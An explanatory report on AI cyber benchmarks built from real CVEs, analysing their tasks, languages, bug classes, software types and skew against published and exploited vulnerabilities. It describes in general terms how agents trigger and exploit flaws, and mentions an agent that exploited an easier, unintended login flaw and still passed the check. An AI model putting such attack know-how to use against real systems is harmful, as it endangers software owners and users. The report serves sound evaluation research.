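# Which languages, bug classes and software types reproducible-CVE benchmarks cover, and what their scores can show

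## What these benchmarks are and what skew means

A reproducible-CVE suite is a benchmark built from real, publicly known security flaws. For each task, its designers take an old version of a program that still has the flaw, set it up on an isolated machine and give it to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, read the results and try again. The score is the share of flaws on which the agent succeeds. AI companies publish these scores with new models as one sign of how well the models could attack software. Two well-known suites are CyberGym, with 1,507 flaws from open-source projects, and CVE-Bench (UIUC), with 40 flaws in web applications. This report adds "UIUC", for the University of Illinois, to distinguish the suite from an unrelated CVE-Bench about repairing flaws.

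GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench (UIUC), according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the other six to its own systems. Over all 40, the score would be about 77% if the model failed the missing six and about 92% if it solved them. A larger uncertainty is how well the score applies to other software. OpenAI called the suite a limited measure of overall cyber risk because it covers only web applications, and flaws in operating systems and their kernels (the core that controls the hardware and all other programs) matter more widely in real operations. How much the 90% shows about other software depends on how closely that software resembles the applications in the benchmark.

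### From a catalogue entry to an attack

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own number, which under the CVE Program's *Terminology* refers to one specific vulnerability, so that people in different organisations know they mean the same flaw. Besides the number, MITRE's *About CVE Records* lists only a brief description and references to reports and advisories as the contents of an entry.

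A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a numbered bug class that thousands of CVEs can share. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, gives examples including SQL injection (CWE-89), in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command, and out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), in which a program writes outside the memory it has set aside.

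*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses CVE-2024-4223, an ordinary web flaw, as its worked example. The flaw is in Tutor LMS, an add-on for running online courses on WordPress websites. In versions up to 2.7.0, several functions did not check whether the person making a request had permission, so someone without an account could add, change or delete data.

A memory bug can occur, for example, when an image viewer written in C sets aside space for a picture based on the size the file declares, then copies in the data without checking that it fits. If there is too much data, the viewer overwrites whatever lies next in memory and usually crashes. In the worst case, an attacker can choose the data that gets written there so that the viewer runs the attacker's code.

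A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or script that triggers a vulnerability, whether or not the attacker gains anything. For the viewer, a PoC is a picture file that crashes it. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as running code or reading protected data. A PoC for the web flaw is nearly an exploit already, since anyone who triggers the flaw has changed data on somebody else's site. Turning a PoC for the memory bug into an exploit can take a great deal more work, which is why Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, call a vulnerability "not yet an attack".

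### What every task needs

A catalogue entry is a long way from a benchmark task. Somebody has to find or make six things, and the Tutor LMS flaw shows what they are:

1. The vulnerable version. Here it is a copy of the add-on no newer than 2.7.0.
2. A build, meaning that version installed or compiled together with everything it depends on.
3. A running target. Zhu and colleagues start one container for the website and another for its database.
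4. A task description. The agent learns which outcomes count as success, which attacks are off limits and, in one setting, what the public entry says about the flaw.
5. A reference PoC or exploit, which proves that the flaw is really there and that an agent could succeed. The Illinois researchers worked theirs out from the published patch.
6. A success check, the automatic test that decides whether the agent has solved the task. In this case a program next to the website looks at whether the site still answers and whether the contents of a database table have changed, among other outcomes.

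A vulnerability that lacks any one of these is left out of the suite. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CyberGym* that public reports such as CVEs often contain only a text description, with no PoC. Zhu and colleagues left out every CVE they could not reproduce, and spent between 5 and 24 person-hours on each one they kept. The part of ExploitGym that covers V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, started with 403 candidates that had a PoC and a known patch, and 185 of them passed validation.

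Builds also stop working over time, because old programs depend on others that disappear or change. For this reason, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) fixed every dependency of its targets to a given date. Other software is excluded before anyone tries to build it. *AgentXploit* (2026), a suite of 72 flaws in 12 projects, accepted only vulnerabilities that could run without proprietary infrastructure and had a check that gives the same result every time. Nobody could rerun the tests without rules like these, but they exclude some kinds of software far more often than others.

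The success check needs particular scrutiny because a faulty one distorts the score without anyone noticing. *CyberEvolver* (2026) uses a version of CVE-Bench (UIUC) that was revised after an audit found that the original counted some direct external requests as successful attacks. Once the check excluded them, reported success rates fell by 10%. OpenAI's 90% comes from version 1.0 of the benchmark.

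Three pieces of machinery recur in nearly all of these suites.

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects and, according to *CyberGym*, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since 2016. The input that made the program fail is a ready-made PoC, so benchmark designers get one of the scarcest of the six parts without having to create it.

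Sanitizers are checks that a developer compiles into a program to crash it and print a report when it makes certain errors, such as misusing memory. Without them, a memory error can go unnoticed, because the viewer might overwrite a few unneeded bytes and keep running. CyberGym counts an attempt as successful only if the agent's input triggers a sanitizer in the version before the patch but not in the version after it, which links the crash to the flaw that the patch fixed. Sanitizers don't detect a missing permission check like the one in Tutor LMS, because the code misuses no memory when it carries out an unauthorized request.

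A container is an isolated package of software that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. A virtual machine is an emulated computer that runs its own kernel. Containers start quickly and take up little space, so designers prefer them for ordinary programs, and they are safe enough as long as the flaw is in the program. They can't serve as targets when the flaw is in the kernel, because the only kernel available is the one the host machine relies on. ExploitGym therefore runs userspace programs (ordinary software that runs outside the kernel) and the browser engine in containers, and gives each connection to a Linux kernel target its own virtual machine.

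### Triggering, exploiting and repairing

Suites built from the same kind of flaw can test different things. In CyberGym, the agent has to trigger a bug, and a crash in the right place is enough. In CVE-Bench (UIUC), it has to exploit one, for instance by reading a protected database table or logging in as the administrator. In other suites, the agent receives the flawed code and has to write a patch.

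Only the exploitation tasks directly measure the ability to attack. Triggering a vulnerability is usually a step toward exploiting it, and sometimes the crash itself does the damage, as when it takes a server offline. But many crashes are no use to an attacker. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on widely used software, it treated crashes and sanitizer reports as leads and required separate proof of any security impact. Repair tasks require some of the same understanding of code, but use it for defense.

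The same model can score very differently on these tasks. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym and 39.5% on ExploitGym, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. Part of that gap may come from the targets, since ExploitGym includes a browser engine and the Linux kernel as well as userspace programs.

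Lee and Brumley's experiment is cleaner because it follows the same 41 V8 bugs from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The eight publicly available models they tested in May 2026 reached the faulty code on nearly every bug and often caused a crash. Only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, on one bug, and only when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public, did so on 18 of the 41. A check for crashes alone would have missed most of that difference. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a new internal set of vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, which OpenAI built because it was concerned that models had already seen the older ones. Current models are therefore quite capable of exploitation, and it still makes sense to measure it separately.

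Repair scores need the same care. In *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in SEC-bench, a suite of C and C++ flaws. A patch passed if the known PoC no longer worked, so it could pass by suppressing that one crash without fixing the underlying flaw. The agent may also have remembered the developers' published fix.

Most suites do not test exploitation. Wang, Schiller and colleagues compare twelve, including their own, and five test it. Two of those five use puzzles from hacking contests instead of flaws in real software. A suite's name is not a reliable guide to whether it tests exploitation. The "E2E" in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) stands for "end to end", but the stages are finding a flaw, producing a PoC and writing a patch, and none requires the agent to gain anything from the flaw.

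### Population, stratum and skew

Even if a suite tests exploitation and its checks are sound, its score is of little use unless it also reflects performance on bugs outside the suite. The target population is the set of vulnerabilities or systems that someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the critical flaws published in a year or the software that runs a hospital. A stratum is one part of a population, divided by language, bug class or software type. Skew is a difference between the mix of tasks in a suite and the mix in its target population.

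A suite is skewed only relative to the population it is meant to represent. CVE-Bench (UIUC) may be a fair sample of critical flaws in open-source web applications, but it is a very poor sample of everything attackers target.

A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of flaws can matter. An agent exploits 90% of web flaws and 30% of kernel flaws, and these rates stay fixed. Two teams each build a suite of 120 tasks.

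| | Web tasks | Kernel tasks | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | 100 | 20 | 90 + 6 = 96 | 80% |
| Second suite | 20 | 100 | 18 + 30 = 48 | 40% |

The agent is the same in both rows. If the target population were half web and half kernel, the correct score would be 60%, which neither suite would produce. If the agent were equally good at both kinds of flaw, the mix would not affect the score. Skew therefore distorts a score only when success rates differ between strata, and whether they differ has to be measured.

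An overall score also makes progress hard to interpret. If a new model scores 85% on the first suite, solving 102 of 120 tasks, its success rate may have risen from 90% to 96% on web flaws with no change on kernel flaws. It may instead have doubled from 30% to 60% on kernel flaws with no change on web flaws. Both changes produce the same score, but a defender would find the second far more alarming.

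Real suites differ from their populations in the language of the code, the bug class and the type of software. These are related, so choosing one partly determines the others. Memory bugs occur largely in C and C++, where the programmer manages memory by hand and the language does not stop a write past the end of a buffer. Most languages popular for web applications manage memory and check bounds automatically, which prevents most such errors in the application's own code. Web applications take text from strangers and pass it to databases and other people's browsers, so injection flaws and missing permission checks are concentrated there. Wang, Shi and colleagues chose memory bugs for CyberGym because sanitizers detect them reliably, and they acknowledge that this choice confines the benchmark mainly to C and C++.

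This makes it hard to say why an agent does better on one suite than on another. If it solves a larger share of a web suite than of a memory-bug suite, the cause could be the language, the bug class or the type of software, and the two scores alone cannot separate these. ExploitGym comes closer to separating them. Its userspace programs, browser engine and kernel are nearly all C or C++ code, and most of their flaws are memory bugs, so mainly the type of software differs between these groups.

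## What the main suites contain

Most large suites take their tasks from either OSS-Fuzz or published CVE entries. CyberGym and similar suites use memory bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in C and C++ programs. The suites built from CVE entries mostly contain flaws in web applications and libraries written in languages such as PHP, Python and JavaScript.

*ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of OSS-Fuzz bugs. It contains 6,138 bugs, rebuilt so that anyone can run them, and other researchers build benchmarks from it. One recent example is *CyberBench* (2026), a public leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models.

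*CVE-Bench* (Peiran Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) introduces the second suite of that name, which starts from CVE entries and tests repair. It is labelled "NAACL" after the conference where they presented it. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that turns CVE entries into runnable tasks, which they used to produce a repair benchmark called LiveCVEBench. OSS-CRS's *CRSBench* mixes real and synthetic flaws and tests automated systems that find and fix them.

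| Suite | Date | Task | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Languages | Main bug classes | Software types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARVO | 2024, enlarged by 2026 | None of its own | 6,138 | 311 | C, C++ | Memory bugs | Open-source programs and libraries |
| CyberGym | 2025 | PoC | 1,507 | 188 | Mainly C, C++ | Out-of-bounds reads, uninitialised values | Open-source programs and libraries |
| CyberGym-E2E | 2026 | Finding, PoC, repair | 920 | 139 | C, C++ | Memory bugs | Document, media and binary-file tools |
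| CyberBench | 2026 | PoC, repair | 60 PoC tasks, 56 repair tasks | – | Mainly C, C++ | Memory bugs | Open-source programs and libraries |
| SEC-bench | 2025 | PoC, repair | 200 | 29 | C, C++ | – | – |
| AutoPatchBench | 2025 | Repair | 136 | 47 | – | – | – |
| BountyBench | 2025 | Finding, PoC, repair | 40 | 25 | – | – | – |
| CVE-Bench (UIUC) | 2025 | Exploitation | 40 | 26 | Mainly PHP, Python | Sorted by outcome: mostly database access and file creation | Web applications |
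| CVE-Bench (NAACL) | 2025 | Repair | 509 | 120 | Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP | More than 16 CWEs | Popular GitHub projects |
| LiveCVEBench | 2026 | Repair | 190 | 153 | 14, led by PHP | 74 CWEs, led by cross-site scripting | Web software, AI tools and others |
| CRSBench | 2026 | Finding, repair | 315 | 124 | Java, C, C++ | Unsafe deserialization, code injection | – |

A dash means the row's source gives no figure or breakdown. The sizes of SEC-bench, AutoPatchBench and BountyBench come from a comparison in *CyberGym-E2E*. It lists 200 vulnerabilities for SEC-bench, but the PatchBench test of Codex used 300 repair tasks.

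The largest suites, ARVO, CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E, each have more than 900 vulnerabilities, nearly all in C or C++. LiveCVEBench is smaller, with 190 tasks, but covers 14 languages.

### A few projects supply much of CyberGym

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, according to the paper Wang, Shi and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One passage of the 2025 preprint counts 187 projects. The ten largest projects supply 37.6% of the tasks, an average of about 57 each, while the other 178 average about five.

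Tasks from the same large project may involve quite different code. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, each produce many executables with different functions. But tasks from the same project also share libraries and coding habits, so a model that learned a lot about FFmpeg in training probably has an advantage on all the FFmpeg tasks. The 1,507 tasks are therefore weaker evidence than 1,507 unrelated ones would be.

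CyberGym-E2E is more concentrated. In its full project list, ten projects hold 463 of the 920 tasks, just over half. Ghostscript, which displays and prints PDF and PostScript documents, has 92 tasks, Binutils has 73 and FFmpeg has 67. Another 55 projects, 40% of the total, have one task each and together account for 6% of the tasks.

A standard measure of concentration puts this in one number. If $p_i$ is the share of tasks that come from project $i$, the effective number of projects is

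$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$N$ equals the number of projects when every project has the same number of tasks, and it falls as a few projects account for a larger share of the tasks. CyberGym-E2E lists 139 projects, but its $N$ is about 28, so it is as concentrated as a suite of 28 projects with equal numbers of tasks.

One likely reason is that CyberGym-E2E uses each project's own tests to check whether an agent's patch breaks anything. Its designers dropped projects whose tests they could not get to work or covered too little of the flawed code. CyberGym does not screen projects by their tests.

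Eight of the ten largest projects in CyberGym-E2E read complicated files. Ghostscript and MuPDF read documents, binutils and libdwarf read compiled programs and their debugging data, FFmpeg reads video, libxml2 reads XML, HarfBuzz reads fonts, and c-blosc2 reads compressed data. The other two are OpenSC, which communicates with smart cards, and mruby, a small implementation of Ruby. The designers acknowledge that this focus on structured input may limit the variety of software.

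Some of these libraries also run inside products that the suite leaves out. Chrome, for instance, uses HarfBuzz (28 tasks in CyberGym-E2E) to lay out text and libwebp (11 tasks) to decode images. But the agent only has to crash a small test program that passes data straight to the library, without getting past any of Chrome's defenses.

### Most of CyberGym's bugs start with a bad read or an unset value

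CyberGym sorts its tasks by crash type, the label a sanitizer prints when it stops a program. Three of the 28 types account for 60.2% of the tasks.

| Crash type | What the program did | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Heap-buffer-overflow read | Read past the end of a block of memory it had reserved | 30.4% |
| Use of uninitialised value | Used memory before storing anything there | 19.0% |
| Wild-address read | Read from an address where it had no data | 10.8% |

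The two kinds of bad read add up to 41.2%. A bad read usually crashes the program or reveals private data. A bad write, like the one in the image viewer described earlier, is more useful for taking control, but CyberGym's success check treats reads and writes the same.

The crash type is only a rough guide to how dangerous a flaw is. It describes the first error the sanitizer caught, and a flaw that begins with a bad read may go on to cause a bad write. Some of the flaws labeled as reads in CyberGym may therefore be more serious than they appear.

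The suite is also less varied than its 28 types suggest. Nearly all of them are different ways of misusing memory, and the rest are other operations whose results C and C++ leave undefined.

The median CyberGym task involves a program of 387,491 lines in 1,117 files. The official fix changes seven lines in one file, and the PoC is 259 bytes long. The agent receives the source code and a description with a median length of 24 words. Much of the work is finding the few relevant lines and constructing an input that reaches them. CyberGym-E2E's programs are larger, with a median of 613,227 lines.

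### CVE-Bench (UIUC) is mostly PHP, and a quarter of it is WordPress

In CVE-Bench (UIUC) the agent gets the address of a running application and has to attack it over the network. Zhu and colleagues sort the 40 tasks by the type of application:

- content management: 12
- AI or machine learning: 7
- business management: 6
- operational monitoring: 4
- web infrastructure: 3
- libraries or packages: 3
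- e-commerce: 2
- computing management, mail servers and web portals: 1 each

Eleven of the 12 content-management tasks concern WordPress or its plugins, which makes WordPress 27.5% of the suite. The most common project in CyberGym-E2E, Ghostscript, makes up 10%. The WordPress plugins come from different developers, so the 11 tasks are less alike than that share might lead readers to expect, but they all run on the same platform, with the same login system and database layout.

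Zhu and colleagues do not break the suite down by language. A tally made for this report, using the main language of each application in their appendix, gives the following picture:

| Main language | Tasks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 24 | WordPress and its plugins (11), Cacti (2), Dolibarr (2) and nine others |
| Python | 8 | LoLLMs (3) and five others |
| Rust | 3 | Spin, Stalwart, PWAsForFirefox |
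| C | 2 | Zabbix, Fluent Bit |
| TypeScript | 2 | Lobe Chat, Jan |
| Java | 1 | Genie |

The tally is approximate because it classifies each entry by the project's main language rather than the language of the flawed code, and both Zabbix and PWAsForFirefox mix languages.

Of the suite's 40 tasks, 32 involve software written in PHP or Python. Some of the targets are only loosely web apps. Stalwart is a mail server, Fluent Bit collects logs, and Zhu and colleagues class the software in three other tasks as libraries or packages. Fluent Bit also has 14 tasks in CyberGym-E2E, so the two kinds of suite occasionally test the same program.

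"Popular" is the least accurate part of the description. Zhu and colleagues set no minimum number of users. Their list includes WordPress, which is popular, but also a payroll system, a billing system, a stock system and a shop for ordering medicine, all little-known PHP projects.

Small projects like these can be easier to attack than their CVE entries suggest. When Zhu and colleagues tested the general-purpose agent AutoGPT on the payroll system, it found an easier flaw in the login form than the one in the CVE entry and used it to log in as the administrator. The success check accepted this because it tests what the attacker achieved, not which flaw was used. A success in this suite may therefore reflect the overall quality of the application more than the agent's ability to exploit a particular CVE.

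Zhu and colleagues classify the flaws by the outcome of their reference exploit, not by CWE. Nine exploits read a protected database table and nine create a file on the server. Seven take the application offline and six raise a user's privileges. Four make the server send a forbidden request, two change the database, two read files and one logs in as the administrator.

The exploits' outcomes are closely tied to the type of software. Five of the seven AI applications have a reference exploit that creates a file, while none of the 11 WordPress tasks does. Even within one suite, this makes it hard to separate the effect of software type from the effect of attack type. The groups are also small, so one extra success among the seven AI tasks raises that group's success rate by 14 percentage points.

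### Suites with more languages

CVE-Bench (NAACL) selects for popularity by taking its 509 CVEs from GitHub repositories with at least 5,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The median for CyberGym is 2,745 stars, so the same rule would exclude at least half of its tasks. It would also exclude some important software simply because it is hosted outside GitHub. CyberGym-E2E gives no star count for its three largest projects, Ghostscript, binutils and FFmpeg, for this reason.

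The suite covers Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP, so it has no language in common with CyberGym's mainly C and C++ code. It is unclear how many of the 509 CVEs belong to each language. The results table lists 15 repairs in Python, 53 in Java, 127 in JavaScript and 38 in PHP, with success rates between 12% and 21%. Dividing each count by its rate and adding the results gives more than 1,400 vulnerabilities, nearly three times the size of the suite. Either some of these numbers are wrong or the counts measure something else.

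LiveCVEBench has the widest range of languages, although a few of them dominate. Luo and colleagues assign 294 language labels to the 190 tasks, since one piece of software can use several languages:

| Language | Labels |
|---|---|
| PHP | 76 |
| JavaScript | 53 |
| Python | 48 |
| Shell | 44 |
| C | 25 |
| TypeScript | 21 |
| Go, Java, C++, Ruby, Rust, C#, Lua and Erlang together | 27 |

The six most common of the 14 languages account for 91% of the labels, so an overall result mostly reflects those six. C#, Lua and Erlang appear once each. PHP appears in 40% of the tasks, and C or C++ in at most 15%. This mix is almost the reverse of CyberGym's but resembles that of CVE-Bench (UIUC), where PHP is the main language of 60% of the tasks.

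LiveCVEBench also has more complicated set-ups than many suites. In 53 of its tasks, the software runs in two or more containers, for example a website and its database. About a tenth of the tasks involve AI tools. Luo and colleagues also used PatchEval, a repair suite with 230 CVEs in Python, JavaScript and Go, but each of its tasks runs in a single container.

CRSBench has 192 vulnerabilities in Java projects and 123 in C and C++ projects. At least a third of the 315 are synthetic, meaning that people wrote them for testing. The most common CWE is unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. It applies to 64 of the vulnerabilities, while code injection (CWE-94) applies to 56 and heap overflow (CWE-122) to 37.

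CRSBench has this mix even though it relies on sanitizers for its success checks, as CyberGym does. Sanitizers for Java can look for dangerous actions, such as running an attacker's code, as well as misused memory. A suite that uses sanitizers can therefore include injection flaws if somebody writes the right checks.

Counts of bug classes are hard to compare between suites and don't show which suite is the most varied. OSS-CRS reports 91 CWEs, but it assigns 693 CWE labels to 315 vulnerabilities, an average of 2.2 each. The same overflow can count as both a heap overflow and an out-of-bounds write. LiveCVEBench has 74 CWEs, and CyberGym's 28 classes are crash types, not CWEs.

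### Several scores rest on the same OSS-Fuzz data

ARVO, CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and CyberBench all derive from OSS-Fuzz. Wang, Shi and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's tasks (91%) from ARVO and collected the other 139 directly from OSS-Fuzz. CyberGym-E2E also uses OSS-Fuzz data, some of it already packaged in ARVO and CyberGym. Vals AI built CyberBench's tasks from ARVO's container images. According to Mei and colleagues, several teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by the US defense research agency DARPA, also used ARVO as a benchmark.

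Overlap between suites makes the evidence look larger than it is. ARVO, CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E list 8,565 vulnerabilities between them, but that total counts most of CyberGym twice. Good results on CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and CyberBench mostly show a model's ability on one kind of software. Good results on CyberGym and CVE-Bench (UIUC) would be better evidence of breadth, because those two suites differ in language, bug class and software type.

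Scores can still vary widely within this family because the suites use different tasks. In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 84.1% of the flaws when given a PoC and a crash report. It succeeded on 37.9% when it had to find, trigger and repair a flaw on a budget of $10 per task. Without the spending limit, the figure rose to 62.6%.

Vals AI's benchmark uses vulnerabilities from after the period that CyberGym covers, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training, but the flaws come from the same source and are of the same kind. Vals AI describes the benchmark as covering one subdomain, mostly memory and similar errors in native code (code compiled to run directly on the processor), and not web security or network intrusion. All 48 entries on its leaderboard of November 5, 2026, are based on OSS-Fuzz data.

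Benchmarks that share a source can also inherit the same mistakes. Mei and colleagues found wrong information about the crash or its fix in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (about one in seven). Wang, Shi and colleagues reran every PoC before and after the patch, which should catch many such errors. Agreement between the benchmarks' scores would not reveal any that remain.

The supply of these tasks will probably keep growing. Mei and colleagues report that Google is finishing work to make ARVO the part of OSS-Fuzz that reproduces vulnerabilities. It will then be even easier to turn new fuzzing results into benchmark tasks.

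## How the suites compare with published and exploited vulnerabilities

Whether CyberGym has too many bad reads, or CVE-Bench (UIUC) too much WordPress, depends on what the suites are supposed to represent. They could represent all published CVEs, the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, or zero-days, which attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available.

Published CVEs are by far the largest population, with about 48,000 added in 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November.

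Attackers appear to exploit very few published vulnerabilities. Google's threat researchers observed attacks on about one in 431 of those disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, to which it adds entries "based on evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). The catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, including 245 added that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026).

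Zero-days are rarer still. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for Google in 2025.

### Bug classes

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks the bug classes behind 39,080 CVEs published between June 2024 and June 2025. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers, is first, followed by SQL injection. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unwanted request, is third, and missing authorization is fourth. The highest-ranked memory bug, the out-of-bounds write, is fifth.

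A rank is not a share, however. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, the score behind the ranking multiplies how common a class is by how severe its flaws are:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of CVEs in the class and $s$ is their average severity. A common but mild class can therefore rank below a rarer, more severe one. Comparing the list with a benchmark requires the CVE counts, which Helme (2026) took from MITRE's raw data.

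| Bug class | Published CVEs | KEV entries | Zero-days, 2025 | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bugs (seven classes) | 11% | 21% | About 35% | Nearly all |
| Out-of-bounds read alone | 2% | 2% | – | At least 30% |
| Cross-site scripting | 19% | 4% | – | None |
| SQL injection | 10% | 2% | – | None |
| Missing authorization | 6% | None | – | None |
| Cross-site request forgery | 4% | None | – | None |
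| Operating-system command injection | 2% | 11% | – | None |
| Unsafe deserialization | 2% | 6% | – | None |
| Missing authentication | 1% | 6% | – | None |

The first column shows Helme's counts divided by 39,080. The KEV column shows MITRE's count for each class divided by 182, the number of exploited flaws MITRE analysed for the same period. A flaw can have more than one label, so the shares overlap a little. A dash means Google gives no figure.

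Published and exploited flaws have very different mixes of bug classes. Helme counts 7,303 cross-site scripting flaws, of which seven, or about one in 1,000, are in the KEV catalogue. For operating-system command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes a command that the machine runs, 20 of 748 are in the catalogue, or about one in 37. Missing authorization and cross-site request forgery together have nearly 3,900 labels and no KEV entries.

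CyberGym over-represents memory bugs relative to published CVEs and, to a lesser degree, exploited flaws and zero-days. Its memory bugs also differ in kind. Of the 39 memory-bug labels in the KEV column, 26 are for out-of-bounds writes or use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Charrier and colleagues single out the same two classes among zero-days. Only three of the 39 labels are for out-of-bounds reads, while heap-overflow reads alone make up 30% of CyberGym. The real gap is probably smaller because crash types record only the first error.

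CRSBench, by contrast, overrepresents unsafe deserialization and code injection. Unsafe deserialization appears in 20% of its vulnerabilities, compared with 2% of published CVEs and 6% of KEV entries. Code injection appears in 18%, compared with 1% of published CVEs and 4% of KEV entries.

CVE-Bench (UIUC) doesn't fit in the table because Zhu and colleagues sort its tasks by outcome. Charrier and colleagues report that attackers used zero-days mainly to run code remotely, and second most often to gain higher privileges. Running code is not one of CVE-Bench's eight outcomes, although an agent may need to do it to achieve some of them.

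The 11% for memory bugs among published CVEs is probably too low. Helme counts 500 out-of-bounds writes and 967 path traversals (flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder). MITRE ranks out-of-bounds writes higher, but their greater severity is unlikely to make up for having half as many CVEs. For the 15 classes at the same level of detail as out-of-bounds writes, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* gives a total 1,863 higher than the sum of Helme's counts. If all 1,863 missing labels belonged to memory bugs, these bugs would make up 16% of published CVEs. Even then, their share of CyberGym would be about six times their share of the catalogue.

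### Software types

Data on software types is less complete because nobody publishes a breakdown of all three populations using the same categories. The table below combines Charrier and colleagues' zero-day count with figures from two security companies. Mondoo (2026) analysed the CVEs published in 2025, and Cyble sorted the 2025 KEV additions by vendor.

| Software type | Published CVEs, 2025 | KEV additions, 2025 | Zero-days, 2025 | CyberGym | CVE-Bench (UIUC) |
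|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress and its plugins | 22% | – | – | None | 27.5% |
| Operating systems, including phones | 19% | At least 20% from Microsoft, Apple and Linux | 43% | None | None |
| Browsers | – | At least 2% | Under 10% | None | None |
| Network and security products | – | At least 12% | 23% | None | None |
| Other business software | – | – | 24% | None | 15% |
| Other open-source software | – | – | – | All | 57.5% |

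The KEV figures are rough. Cyble lists 39 additions for Microsoft and names ten other vendors or projects with at least five each. Six of those ten (Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti, Citrix, D-Link and SonicWall) mainly sell products for networks or remote access, and together they account for at least 30 of the 245 additions. Microsoft and Apple also make software other than operating systems. "None" refers to whole products, not to the libraries inside them.

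CVE-Bench (UIUC) is fairly close to the published catalogue in its share of WordPress vulnerabilities, at 27.5% against 22%. By the same standard, it has far too many AI applications, which make up seven of its 40 tasks, or 17.5%. Google's researchers counted just over 1,500 flaws in AI-related software among the roughly 61,000 disclosed between January and August 2026, or about 2.5%. Help Net Security adds that researchers have confirmed exploitation of only a handful.

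The suites differ most from the vulnerabilities that attackers use. Operating systems and network or security products account for 60 of the 90 zero-days, and neither suite has a task from either group. ExploitGym does include the Linux kernel and Chrome's V8 engine, but not Windows, phones or firewalls. ExploitBench consists entirely of V8 bugs, so it heavily over-represents browsers, even compared with zero-days.

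A benchmark designer limited to open-source software could rebuild at most two of the five flaws that CISA added to KEV on 29 September 2025. Those two were in Adminer, a web tool for managing databases, and Sudo, which lets users of Linux and similar systems run commands with higher privileges. The other three were in commercial products: Cisco's operating system for network equipment, Fortra's GoAnywhere file-transfer software and Libraesva's email security gateway.

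Attacks on phones are even harder to reproduce. An entry that CISA added on 3 June 2025 concerns a flaw in the graphics software of Qualcomm chips. Charrier and colleagues saw attackers combine this flaw with one in Chrome and another in a Qualcomm driver on Android devices. Rebuilding the attack would require the right chip and all three flaws, whereas a task in CyberGym or CVE-Bench (UIUC) normally concerns one flaw in one program.

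### Who assigns the numbers

The contents of the published catalogue depend heavily on the numbering authorities, the organisations that may assign CVE numbers, even though anyone can report a flaw and nobody has to catch an attacker exploiting it. Three of these authorities assigned 39% of the CVEs published in 2025. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress, assigned 7,007, according to figures from Cisco's Jerry Gamblin in The Stack. Mondoo counts 5,901 for VulDB, a vulnerability database, and 5,803 for the Linux kernel developers.

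Patchstack and Wordfence, another WordPress specialist, together assigned 10,474 CVEs, 5.3 times as many as Microsoft, Google and Apple combined. Almost all WordPress flaws were in plugins, and only seven were in WordPress itself. The numbers reflect how closely Patchstack and Wordfence examine plugins as much as how insecure the plugins are.

The specialists' work also affects the mix of bug classes. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) counts 729 cross-site scripting, 279 missing-authorization and 251 cross-site request forgery flaws for the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, WordPress would account for about 1,000 request-forgery flaws a year, more than half of the 1,682 that Helme counts across all software. If Patchstack and Wordfence closed, the catalogue would list far fewer new request-forgery flaws, but websites would be no safer.

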